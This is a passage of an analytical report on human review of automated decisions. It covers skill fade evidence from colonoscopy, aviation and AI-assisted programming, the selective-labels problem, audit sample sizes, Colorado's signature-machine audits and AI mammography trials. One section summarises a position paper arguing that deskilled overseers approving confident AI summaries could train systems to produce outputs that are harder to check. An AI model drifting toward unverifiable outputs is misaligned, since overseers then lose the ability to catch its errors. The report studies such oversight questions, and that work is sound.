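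The two results conflict less than they seem to. The Polish interval and the one for experienced Norwegian doctors both include odds ratios from 0.76 to 0.89. In that range, a doctor who starts at 28 per cent would lose about two to five percentage points. A rough test of the difference between the two odds ratios gives a p-value of about 0.07, so chance could explain the gap even if the outcome measures had been the same.

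Timing could also explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the software enough to lose any skill, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

The Polish result doesn't look much like skill fade in the strict sense, because the doctors kept practising without AI, performing 648 of the 1,382 later colonoscopies unaided. After nearly three decades in the job, few doctors would forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it, and Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that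 he suspected over-reliance.

The software may not have caused the drop. The number of colonoscopies nearly doubled between the two periods, because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Busy doctors may inspect the bowel faster and find less. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, criticises the study for not reporting how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, when they do most of their inspection. She also thinks differences between the patients probably remained after statistical adjustment. The largest fall, 12 percentage points, occurred at the centre with the highest starting rate, where some decline was likely by chance alone.

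The Polish doctors also did not clearly miss more of the dangerous growths. They found about six advanced adenomas per 100 colonoscopies in both periods, and cancer in 6 of 795 patients before and 8 of 648 after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, and a small adenoma left in place can become cancer years later. If the relation Zhang and colleagues cite were causal and also held in reverse, a six-point fall would mean about a fifth more cancers after colonoscopy.

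One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that a loss of unaided skill may not matter if doctors and AI together find more cancer. Randomised trials give this view some support. In a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, detection software raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. But the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients with the software on, no improvement on their 28.4 per cent before they had it.

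A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed endoscopists over three years and across more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. It found no decline in their performance without AI, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that the study was done at a single centre and that the research team included developers of the software. Doctors can also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

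Together, the colonoscopy studies make it plausible that skill dips temporarily in people who use AI on some days and not on others, but they give no good evidence of a lasting loss. All the doctors studied kept performing colonoscopies, so their results are a poor guide to a reviewer who stops reviewing entirely for a year.

### Which skills pilots keep

In one study, airline pilots' physical flying skills held up better than their mental ones. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots still scanned their instruments and handled the controls well, even if they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising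 that an instrument had failed. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

Reviewing flags is much more like recognising a failed instrument than like steering. But Casner and colleagues had no scores from before the pilots began using automation, so the weakness they found could have existed already. Physical skills may fade too. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did.

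*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur et al., 1998), the standard reference on how fast skills fade, is a meta-analysis of 189 results from 53 publications. People lost almost nothing immediately after training, but after more than a year without practice their performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person then does worse than about 92 per cent of people did before the gap. Skill faded faster for mental tasks than for physical ones, and faster for tasks that depend on accuracy than for those that depend on speed.

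Reviewing is mental work that depends on accuracy, so on this evidence it is among the skills that fade fastest. But the 1.4 figure is probably too high for an experienced reviewer who moves to related work, because the meta-analysis covers people who learned a particular skill and then didn't use it at all. A reviewer who moves to investigating complicated fraud still uses much of what she needs to judge a fraud flag, unlike one who moves to sales.

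### Whether dismissing false positives is useful practice

A reviewer who has dismissed thousands of false positives knows what harmless cases look like. She has seen honest customers buy jewellery abroad at three in the morning, so she may notice sooner when a purchase doesn't fit. Because the machine flags the harmless cases that most resemble errors, reviewing them also gives her practice in telling the two apart, which is the skill she needs.

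People learn from experience mainly when they find out whether they were right. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed that experts can trust their intuition only if their field has regular patterns and they have had a good chance to learn them through feedback. Flag reviewers often get no feedback on the cases they dismiss. In the worked example, reviewers who catch 96 serious errors among 20,000 flags wrongly dismiss another 64. If they correctly dismissed all the other flags, about one dismissal in 310 would be wrong. Unless someone traces the harm back to that dismissal, the reviewer will remember the case as a false alarm.

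Reviewers in such a queue mostly practise clicking "dismiss". Anthropic's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had seen, which suggests that clearing prompts did not sharpen their judgment. But that was a single session, and habits formed in an afternoon may differ from what reviewers learn over a year. Reviewers also learn less from each repetition. The five-hundredth false alarm caused by the same badly written rule probably teaches a reviewer nothing that the first fifty didn't.

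Mammography offers some indirect evidence. Buist and colleagues (2011) compared 120 American radiologists who read different numbers of mammograms each year. Those who read more raised fewer false alarms but found about the same share of cancers. Reading many healthy scans may teach radiologists what they can safely ignore without making them any better at spotting cancer. But the study did not assign workloads at random, and the radiologists were reading ordinary scans, not checking ones a machine had flagged.

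The colonoscopy and pilot studies examined people doing a task with and without automation, not people clearing its false alarms, so they don't settle whether routine review maintains skill. A direct test would randomly assign equally skilled reviewers to the full queue or the filtered one for several months. Both groups would then judge the same new cases, some containing serious errors, without the machine's help. If the full-queue group recognised more of the errors, dismissing false alarms would have some training value. An organisation that already plans to cut its queue could run this test by introducing the filter for half the team first.

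### Newcomers who never acquire the skill

A newcomer may never develop the skill that an experienced reviewer can lose and relearn. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this risk with 52 programmers who were learning Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half could use an AI assistant that could write the full, correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding errors.

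The programmers who had used AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the others, and the gap was widest on the debugging questions, according to InfoQ (2026). Those questions bear most directly on oversight, because a reviewer of AI-written code also has to find errors in code they didn't write. The AI users had finished the tasks only about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance. Shen and Tamkin think the unassisted group learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them alone.

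How people used the assistant also seems to have mattered. The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Average quiz scores ranged from 24 to 39 per cent for the three patterns in which people left most of the thinking to the assistant, and from 65 to 86 per cent for the three in which they asked for explanations or worked to understand the code. With only about 26 people across six patterns, these averages are imprecise. The programmers also chose their own approach, so the more curious or able ones may have asked better questions.

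The participants were new to the library, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, although InfoQ calls them mostly junior. The experiment therefore applies to experienced people learning something unfamiliar, such as reviewers who have just moved to a new job. If these reviewers learn to investigate complex cases by asking an AI for the answer, they may be slow to become good investigators.

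The experiment was short, and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so the results don't show whether the gap would last. The instructions also told everyone to finish as fast as possible, which may have discouraged the AI group from studying what the assistant wrote. But the researchers assigned the assistant at random, which makes this stronger evidence of causation than the Polish study. The work also came from Anthropic, which sells a coding agent and had little commercial reason to want this result.

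The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists, who had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, had a milder version of the same experience. The software raised the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent. Pedersen and colleagues had expected some of that gain to persist, but after adjustment for differences between patients, no measurable gain remained once the software was gone. The doctors had not become worse, but they had not learned from the software either.

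A filtered queue gives new reviewers more serious errors per hour to learn from, but it lacks the easy cases on which beginners usually start. A training set of old cases with known outcomes could supply both. Trainees would decide each case before seeing its outcome, and would start with a realistic share of harmless cases.

### Whether oversight itself wears down skill

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument, claiming that overseeing AI agents damages the abilities that oversight requires. People who supervise an agent have fewer chances to look for evidence, compare explanations and build up knowledge. They come to accept a fluent plan or a passed test as a sign that the work is sound. Over time, they know less about the task and are less able to tell when the agent has gone wrong.

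They also describe how the damage could spread to the automated systems themselves. Companies use people's approvals to train and evaluate these systems. If tired or deskilled users approve confident summaries without checking them, training may favour systems that produce such summaries, which are even harder to check. Since Meta uses reviewers' labels to improve its algorithms, worse reviewing there could eventually lead to worse detection.

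This position paper presents no new data. Much of its evidence concerns people who use AI to do their work, such as writing an essay, rather than people who check decisions a machine has already made. The paper also groups skill loss with fatigue and over-reliance, although these call for different remedies. The part about training describes a plausible mechanism but does not test it.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The reply is reasonable, but the Norwegian results give the objection some support, because doctors who stopped using the software performed about as well as before.

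If Mitchell and colleagues are right, keeping everyone on routine flags won't prevent skill fade, because clearing flags is the kind of oversight they think causes it. Moving reviewers to work in which they gather evidence and reach their own conclusions could protect their skills better. The World Economic Forum article on oversight gives a similar example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and may lose the ability to sense what a contract has left out. Drafting some contracts might restore that ability, though reviewing more AI drafts wouldn't.

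### Ways to keep skills in use

Some professions require a minimum amount of practice. American airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and American radiologists who read mammograms must have read 960 in the previous two years. Such rules are easy to check, but they count all cases rather than the chances to recognise a dangerous one. In the worked example, a reviewer who clears 500 flags a month sees about four serious errors in the original queue and 36 in the filtered one. A minimum for reviewers should therefore specify how many serious errors they must judge, with planted test cases making up any shortfall.

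Existing research does not show how many cases people must review to keep their skill. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainee endoscopists needed 325 colonoscopies in men and 539 in women to reach an adequate detection rate, but keeping the skill may take far fewer than learning it.

Rotating reviewers spreads the practice over more people. In the worked example, the organisation could assign the filtered queue to four of its ten reviewers or have all ten take turns.

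| Arrangement | Reviewers | Hours each a month | Serious errors each person sees a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flags, full-time team | 10 | 167 | 16 |
| Filtered flags, full-time team | 4 | 167 | 36 |
| Filtered flags, shared by everyone | 10 | 67 | 14 |

With rotation, each of the ten reviewers spends two-fifths as much time on review as before but sees nearly as many serious errors. With a small permanent team, four people get more than twice as much practice and the other six get none. Rotation also gives the organisation ten people to call on if the filter fails and the queue suddenly grows. But the organisation has to keep all ten up to date with the rules, and it gives up whatever the four specialists would have gained from extra practice.

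Polish endoscopists roughly alternated between AI-assisted and unassisted work, and their unassisted detection still fell. If they were simply less careful on days without AI, alternating by the day may be the wrong pattern. Longer spells without AI might give people time to recover their old habits, which would fit the Norwegian results, but neither study compared schedules. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task but don't say how often people should switch.

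Simulation lets reviewers practise on errors that are too rare to meet at work. A bank could rebuild an old fraud case, hide the outcome and have reviewers request documents and question someone playing the customer before deciding. This exercises the investigation as well as the final judgment, and mistakes do no harm. The main limitation, which Bainbridge identified, is that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of. Trainers can partly address this by changing the details each time, so that reviewers have to reason about the case instead of recalling the answer.

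Regular tests without the machine show whether these measures are working. Sánchez argues that hospitals should measure clinicians' performance directly, both with and without AI. British breast screening readers already assess themselves on sets of scans with known outcomes through a national scheme called PERFORMS. A test for flag reviewers would use past cases, including some with serious errors, and leave out the scores, highlights and suggested decisions.

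An announced test measures what reviewers can do when they try, while planted test cases measure what they do on an ordinary day. Comparing the results helps separate skill fade from inattention. If a team catches 85 per cent of the errors in the test but 60 per cent of the planted ones, it still has the skill and needs fewer distractions or shorter shifts. If it catches 60 per cent of both, it probably needs training. The comparison works only if the two sets of cases are equally hard.

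The organisation should give the first test before it changes the queue. Otherwise it will not be able to tell whether its reviewers have got worse, just as Casner and colleagues could not tell with pilots. To have a four in five chance of detecting a fall from 70 to 60 per cent in the share of serious errors caught, it needs roughly 350 judgments of such errors in each round, for example 18 reviewers judging 20 errors each. A small team would have to pool its results over a year.

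Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the results to rate individual staff. Reviewers who fear for their jobs have an incentive to rehearse for the test or share the answers, so their scores may stay high after they lose the skill. Using the results only to decide who needs practice, and replacing the test cases regularly, would reduce that incentive.

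## Checking decisions that no human reviews

When a decision is fully automated, usually nobody records whether it was right. An organisation that cuts human review therefore loses much of the evidence it needs to tell whether the cut was safe. It can recover some by having people audit a sample of the unreviewed decisions, but serious errors are so rare that a random sample contains very few.

### Missing outcomes

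In the worked example, the organisation learns of a serious error only if the system flags it and a reviewer recognises it. The organisation's records therefore show the system flagging 100 per cent of serious errors, but it actually flags 160 out of 200. The records would still show 100 per cent if it flagged only 50.

Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned for trial, which is what courts want their risk-assessment software to predict. The child protection hotlines in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) are closer to flag review, because the outcome becomes known only if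 staff decide to take up the call. Medicine has a related problem called verification bias. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when doctors establish the true diagnosis only in patients they selected for further testing.

The gap also distorts retraining. Let *X* be the information the system has about a case, let *Y* = 1 mean that the case is a serious error, and let *D* = 1 mean that a person decided to investigate it. Engineers want the model to estimate P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the chance of a serious error given that information. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on the observed outcomes instead estimates P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1), the chance of a serious error given the same information among the cases people chose to investigate.

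In the worked example, 7.2 per cent of the filtered flags are serious errors, compared with 0.02 per cent of all decisions. Engineers can correct for this difference in rates, but not for kinds of error that never reach a reviewer. If they label every unreviewed case harmless, the 56 serious errors outside the filtered queue enter the training data as examples of good decisions, and the next version of the model may make the same mistakes with more confidence.

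The surviving records are also skewed toward false positives. Each dismissed flag is recorded as one, but a case the machine fails to flag leaves no record. Engineers who use these records to adjust the system will find many reasons to make it flag less and few to make it flag more.

Statistical methods can make up for missing outcomes only under strong assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact error rates by assuming that, among cases that look alike in the records, whether someone observed the outcome is unrelated to what it was, and that every kind of case had some chance of being observed. A filter that always clears certain cases breaks the second assumption. A random audit satisfies both, because chance alone decides which cases people check. Raghu and colleagues could identify eye images that were safe to automate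 only because doctors had graded every image in a small test set, including the ones the network would have handled alone.

### How many cases a random audit needs

Suppose a share *p* of the machine's decisions are serious errors and auditors check *n* decisions at random. The chance that none of them is an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small, this is close to *e*^(−*np*), which falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. If the auditors find no errors, they can therefore be 95 per cent confident that

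*p* < 3 / *n*

*Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug researchers use it to estimate how common a side effect could be when they have not yet seen a case. For example, *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, calculated in advance that finding no liver problems among 1,250 patients would put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000.

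To show that serious errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 decisions, auditors need to review about 30,000 cases and find none. At five minutes each, that is 2,500 hours, or 15 months of full-time work for one person.

The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a finding of zero events depends on how thoroughly researchers looked. If auditors recognise only a share *a* of errors, the limit becomes 3 / (*an*). If they recognise 60 per cent, they need 50,000 clean cases to establish a limit of 1 in 10,000, which takes almost 4,200 hours. An organisation can estimate *a* by planting cases with known errors among those the auditors check.

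Finding even one error raises the requirement further.

| Serious errors found | Upper limit on the error rate | Audits needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Audits needed if auditors recognise 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / *n* | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / *n* | 47,000 | 79,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 / *n* | 63,000 | 105,000 |

Even when a system is good, an audit sample will often contain a serious error. The unflagged decisions in the worked example contain one serious error in 24,500, well under the target of 1 in 10,000, yet an audit of 30,000 would include at least one about seven times in ten. A sample with no serious errors would not be very reassuring either, because an error rate just below 1 in 10,000 would still mean about 98 serious errors a month among the 980,000 unflagged decisions, more than twice the actual 40.

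### Spending the freed hours on audits

The filter in the worked example saves 1,000 hours a month, enough for 12,000 five-minute audits. Their findings would depend on where the audited cases come from.

| | Unflagged decisions | Flags the filter cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 980,000 | 18,000 |
| Serious errors among them | 40 | 16 |
| Serious errors expected in 12,000 audits | 0.5 | 11 |
| Errors recognised, if auditors catch 60% | 0.3 | 6 |

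Auditors of the unflagged decisions would find nothing in about three months out of four. Auditors of the cleared flags would catch about six additional serious errors a month, but they would be reviewing two-thirds of the flags that the filter was supposed to spare people, which would use up all the time it saved.

The 60 per cent figure may also be too high. Only about one cleared flag in 1,100 is a serious error, compared with one in 125 in the original queue, and people miss more errors when errors are rarer. Auditors who know that a machine has already cleared every case may also expect to find nothing.

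A smaller audit can still measure how many serious errors the filter drops. If people check one in ten of the cleared flags, or 1,800 a month, the work takes 150 hours a month and they recognise about one serious error in that time. One month of checking gives little information. After a year they would have recognised about 12 serious errors and could estimate that the filter drops about 200 a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 100 to 350. The true figure in the example is 192.

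The same audit would reveal a breakdown in the filter fairly quickly. If an update made the filter clear half of the 160 flagged errors instead of a tenth, auditors would recognise about five a month. If managers investigate whenever auditors recognise four or more, they will have a false alarm about one month in 60 and will notice the breakdown in its first month about seven times in ten. But they would usually overlook a moderate decline. If the filter's misses rose from 16 to 24 a month, auditors would recognise enough errors to prompt an investigation only about one month in 17.

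A random audit of this size can therefore estimate an error rate and reveal a large change in it, but it catches only about one of the 56 serious errors that the machine lets through each month.

### Signature machines in Colorado

Colorado election officials audit automated approvals in this way. Most voters there receive a ballot by mail and sign the return envelope, and officials compare the signature with earlier ones on file. Counties may let a machine accept matching signatures and set the others aside for people to check. In Mesa County, the machine set aside about half of early envelopes, according to The Business Times' *How three fraudulent ballots got through the mail-in voting process*.

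Colorado Regulations' *Elections Conducted by the County Clerk and Recorder* requires counties to audit the signatures their machines accept. At the start of each election, the county runs at least the first 150 envelopes through the machine, and a bipartisan team checks the signatures it accepted. After that, a bipartisan team checks a random sample of at least 5% of machine-accepted signatures each day. If both members agree that election judges would have refused a signature the machine accepted, the county must stop using the machine immediately, tell the Secretary of State and work with the state on a solution.

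The opening test can reveal only large faults. If the machine accepts 75 of the 150 envelopes and people agree with all 75, the rate of wrong acceptances could still be as high as 4 per cent. The daily audit is much more informative. In a county where the machine accepts 100,000 signatures, people check 5,000 of them. If they find no wrong acceptances, the rate is below 6 in 10,000, which means up to 60 envelopes could still have been wrongly accepted.

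Human judges might not pass if the same rule applied to them. The Colorado Department of State reported preliminary results from a pilot audit of human signature checks in eight counties. Auditors reviewed 4,410 randomly chosen decisions and would have rejected 11 signatures that judges had accepted and accepted 43 that judges had rejected. A machine with 11 doubtful acceptances in 4,410 would have to stop after about 400 audited signatures, on average. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, because people often get the signatures that a machine could not match. The pilot hid the original decision from the auditors, although some counties found this difficult to arrange.

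The state has since tightened its checks on human judges. The Colorado Department of State's *Notice of Permanent Adoption* (2025) requires counties to audit 2 per cent of each judge's decisions or 50 decisions, whichever is less, and bars judges from auditing their own work. An audit that finds no errors in 50 decisions shows only that the judge's error rate is below about 6 per cent.

Colorado's audits of vote counting show that a much larger sample can establish that errors are rare. The Colorado Sun reports that audits from 2019 to 2024 covered more than a million votes and found one that a machine had counted wrongly. If those votes were typical, the error rate is below about five in a million. But checking a vote against a marked ballot is much easier than deciding whether a payment was fraudulent, and auditors make mistakes even with ballots. According to The Durango Herald, small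 discrepancies usually come from human error during the audit, so someone should examine a discrepancy before blaming the machine.

An audit can also come too late to undo the error it finds. Officials separate each accepted ballot from its envelope so that nobody can tell how a person voted. After that, they can stop the signature machine but can't withdraw a ballot it wrongly accepted. If a decision can't be reversed, the organisation has to audit it before it takes effect.

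### Aiming the checks

In the pilot, random selection gave auditors mostly accepted signatures and relatively few rejections. An organisation can learn more about a small group of decisions by oversampling it, which means auditing a larger share of that group than of the rest. Colorado adjusts its vote-counting audits to the stakes. Under Colorado Regulations, the closest of the contests chosen for audit determines how many ballots people examine.

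Oversampling error-prone cases exaggerates the overall error rate unless auditors correct for it. If they select case *i* with probability π*ᵢ*, they should count an error found there as 1/π*ᵢ* errors. An error in a case with a one in ten chance of selection then counts as ten errors if the case is selected, so the estimate is right on average.

Suppose half of the 40 serious errors among the unflagged decisions are in a group of 20,000 high-harm decisions, such as large transfers and permanent deletions. The organisation does most of its 12,000 audits in that group. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that auditors recognise every error.

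| | High-harm group | All other unflagged decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 20,000 | 960,000 |
| Serious errors | 20 | 20 |
| Audits | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 2 | 1 in 480 |
| Errors expected in the sample | 10 | 0.04 |
| Weight of each error found | 2 | 480 |

The auditors now find about ten serious errors, where a simple random sample of the same size would have found about 0.5. Without weights, ten errors in 12,000 audits would imply about 820 among all the unflagged decisions. With weights, the estimate averages the true figure of 40 but varies widely from month to month. In about 24 months out of 25, the auditors find no errors in the second group and the estimate is around 20. In the other month they find one, and the estimate is around 500. The organisation should therefore report the groups separately. It also has to give every group some chance of selection,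 because weighting can't correct for a group that nobody samples.

New kinds of cases need heavy sampling at first because the system's scoring is based on cases unlike them. A bank that begins accepting a new payment method could audit the first few hundred payments, then a smaller share if the results are good.

An organisation can also find likely errors by running a second model, preferably one built by different people from different data, and having auditors examine the cases where the two models disagree. Auditors still need to check a random sample of the cases where the models agree, because both may make the same mistake.

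Appeals and complaints bring in people who know things the organisation does not. Colorado texts voters when a ballot with a suspicious signature arrives in their name, and a voter who never sent one can then report it. But complaints come mostly from people the decision hurt, such as a customer wrongly refused a refund. A fraudster wrongly given a refund will not complain. Weighting the complaints doesn't correct for this, because nobody knows how likely each error was to produce one.

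Staff can also start from a known harm, such as a disputed payment or a lawsuit, and trace it back. Checking whether the system flagged the case, whether the filter cleared it and whether a reviewer dismissed it shows them which step needs attention. In Mesa County, three fraudulent ballots got through, and the right remedy depends on whether a machine or a person accepted them. In medicine, cancers found between screenings provide a similar check. But this evidence arrives late and covers only the harms that come to light.

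### Withdrawing review in stages

US regulators required the maker of an early medical screening machine to proceed in steps. The AutoPap examined Pap smears, slides of cells that technicians check for signs of cervical cancer. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in September 1995, agency records show. According to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*, the approval covered only a second check of slides that people had already screened. The machine could catch errors in that role, but a person still read every slide. A year later, an FDA advisory panel opposed its use as the first screener and asked for new studies comparing it with ordinary human review. The maker returned with data on about 31,500 slides and a proposal to exempt some slides from human review, Citeline's *In Brief* reports. The company claimed that the machine was better than current practice at finding several kinds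 of abnormal smear.

Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme tested its software on cases that people had already graded. *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme* (2024) describes the software, which sorts patients into those with no retinopathy and those who need human grading. Before national use, the software had to perform as well in other centres as it had in an earlier study. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology, the test covered 78,601 images from 33,535 consecutive patients, and the software maintained its performance. Senior eye doctors settled the cases in which the software found no disease but the human graders had recorded more than mild disease or an unreadable image. This procedure could not reveal disease that both the software and the graders had missed.

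The programme kept checking the software's results after people stopped grading the images it cleared. WHO's *Scotland, United Kingdom* describes continuous internal checks and external checks twice a year. Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Diabetic eye screening* (2026) requires local health boards to take part in the external scheme. It is less specific than Colorado's rule because it sets no minimum share of machine-cleared images for people to recheck.

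An organisation can first run a new filter without acting on its results. In the worked example, people would still review all 20,000 flags while the software recorded which ones it would have cleared, without showing them. In a month, reviewers would recognise 96 serious errors, of which the filter would have cleared about ten if it and the reviewers make unrelated mistakes. That suggests the filter keeps 90 per cent of serious errors, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 82 to 94 per cent. Three months of data would narrow the interval to about 86 to 93 per cent. If the filter keeps only 86 per cent, the break-even rule requires reviewers of the shorter queue to catch 70 per cent of serious errors, so the organisation also needs planted test cases to check that they do.

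This comparison leaves out the serious errors that reviewers fail to recognise, so the filter's true *k* may be below 90 per cent. A slower second review of a random sample of dismissed flags would give some idea of how many such errors there are.

An organisation should first stop reviewing the categories of decision where errors do the least harm. A finance department might let the filter clear small refunds while people continue to check every flagged transfer to a supplier. Mistakes then do little harm while the organisation learns how the filter fails. But good results on refunds are weak evidence that the filter will work on transfers, because thieves have more reason to study the controls on large payments. The organisation should therefore compare the filter with full review in each category before people stop checking that category.

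The organisation should decide in advance which audit result will restore human review, because managers who have grown used to the savings have a motive to explain away a bad month. Colorado's limit is a single bad acceptance, which makes sense for a machine that should accept only close matches. The same limit, applied to the monthly audit of 1,800 cleared flags, would restore full review in about six months out of ten even if the filter were working as planned. A limit of four errors would suit that filter better.

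The written rule must also specify which categories return to review, who gives the order and what must happen before the filter can resume. Auditors should draw cases every day, as they do in Colorado, and keep a running count. If a filter suddenly clears half of the flagged errors, it lets through 64 more a month than planned, and an organisation that checks its audit only at the end of the month will miss all of them until then. The plan also requires enough people who still know the work to take on the full queue again.

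## Evidence from breast cancer screening

In many European countries, two radiologists read every screening mammogram (a breast X-ray), but radiologists are in short supply. Researchers have therefore tested whether software can take over some of the reading. Their trials are far larger than the studies of permission prompts and drug alerts, and most of the results are favourable. However, the software usually both sorted the images and helped people read them.

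### Why screening is a strong test

Cancers are about as rare in screening as serious errors are in the worked example. In the ordinary screening group of the Swedish trial described below, about 7 women in 1,000 had a cancer found by screening or diagnosed later, while in the worked example 8 flags in 1,000 were serious errors. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in Germany's screening programme interpret hundreds of images a week, most of them without signs of cancer.

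Unlike in most review work, many misses in breast cancer screening are discovered later. An *interval cancer* is a breast cancer diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. These cancers tend to be aggressive. In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Kristina Lång, who led the Swedish trial, calls their frequency a central measure of how effective a screening test is.

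Not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the screening images of 46 women who later had an interval cancer. They classified 17 per cent of the cases as misses and 41 per cent as truly normal, and saw slight signs in the rest. Some misses never become interval cancers, because a slow-growing tumour may go unnoticed until the next screening. In a randomised trial, though, cancers that nobody could have seen should be about equally common in both groups, so a large difference in interval cancers would point to a difference in misses.

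### MASAI: one reader in place of two

In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), one radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas in examinations scoring 8 or higher. If a woman was in the top 1 per cent of risk, radiologists recalled her for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false.

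A radiologist still read every image. The number of readings fell by 44 per cent, close to the 45 per cent expected if a tenth of the images get two readings and the rest get one, which makes 110 readings per 100 images instead of 200.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
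| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers, including interval cancers, that screening detected. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

The main question was whether AI-supported reading would lead to more interval cancers. MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, in which researchers decide beforehand how much worse the new method may be and then check whether the data rule out anything worse. The MASAI team set the limit at 20 per cent more interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports a rate 12 per cent lower with AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. AI-supported reading therefore narrowly met the limit. The 12 per cent fall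 could easily be due to chance, and the data are also consistent with an increase of about one interval cancer per 3,000 women screened.

The higher sensitivity is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that AI-supported screening misses fewer harmful cancers. With about 53,000 women in each group, AI-supported screening detected roughly 75 more cancers than double reading, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). Most of the extra cancers would therefore not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Detecting them still raises sensitivity because the calculation excludes undiagnosed cancers. If interval cancers had stayed at the double-reading rate of 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity in the AI group would still have been about 78 per cent.

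Those extra cancers may have been dangerous ones that radiologists caught early, or growths that would never have caused harm. Doctors call the detection of harmless growths *overdiagnosis*, and it can lead to unnecessary treatment. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert position paper, favours early detection as the explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Treatment works best on such tumours, but a harmless tumour could look the same. Results from the next screening round should help distinguish the two explanations, because fewer cancers should appear in the AI group if radiologists had already caught them early.

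The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the worse kinds, including 75 invasive cancers compared with 89 without AI, and 43 cancers of generally more aggressive subtypes compared with 59. Chance could explain either difference. Sensitivity did not improve for in-situ cancers, which have not yet spread into surrounding tissue. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that it was 90.7 per cent with AI and 91.8 per cent without.

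### AITIC: images that no one reads

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, went further by letting AI software decide most cases without a radiologist. The software counted images with a risk score of 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the results in Nature Medicine as *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026).

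The trial had a paired design, in which the researchers applied ordinary double reading and the AI strategy in parallel to the images of all 31,301 women. Because each woman served as her own comparison, differences between groups of women could not affect the result. The design also protected patients, since two people read even the images that the software had cleared.

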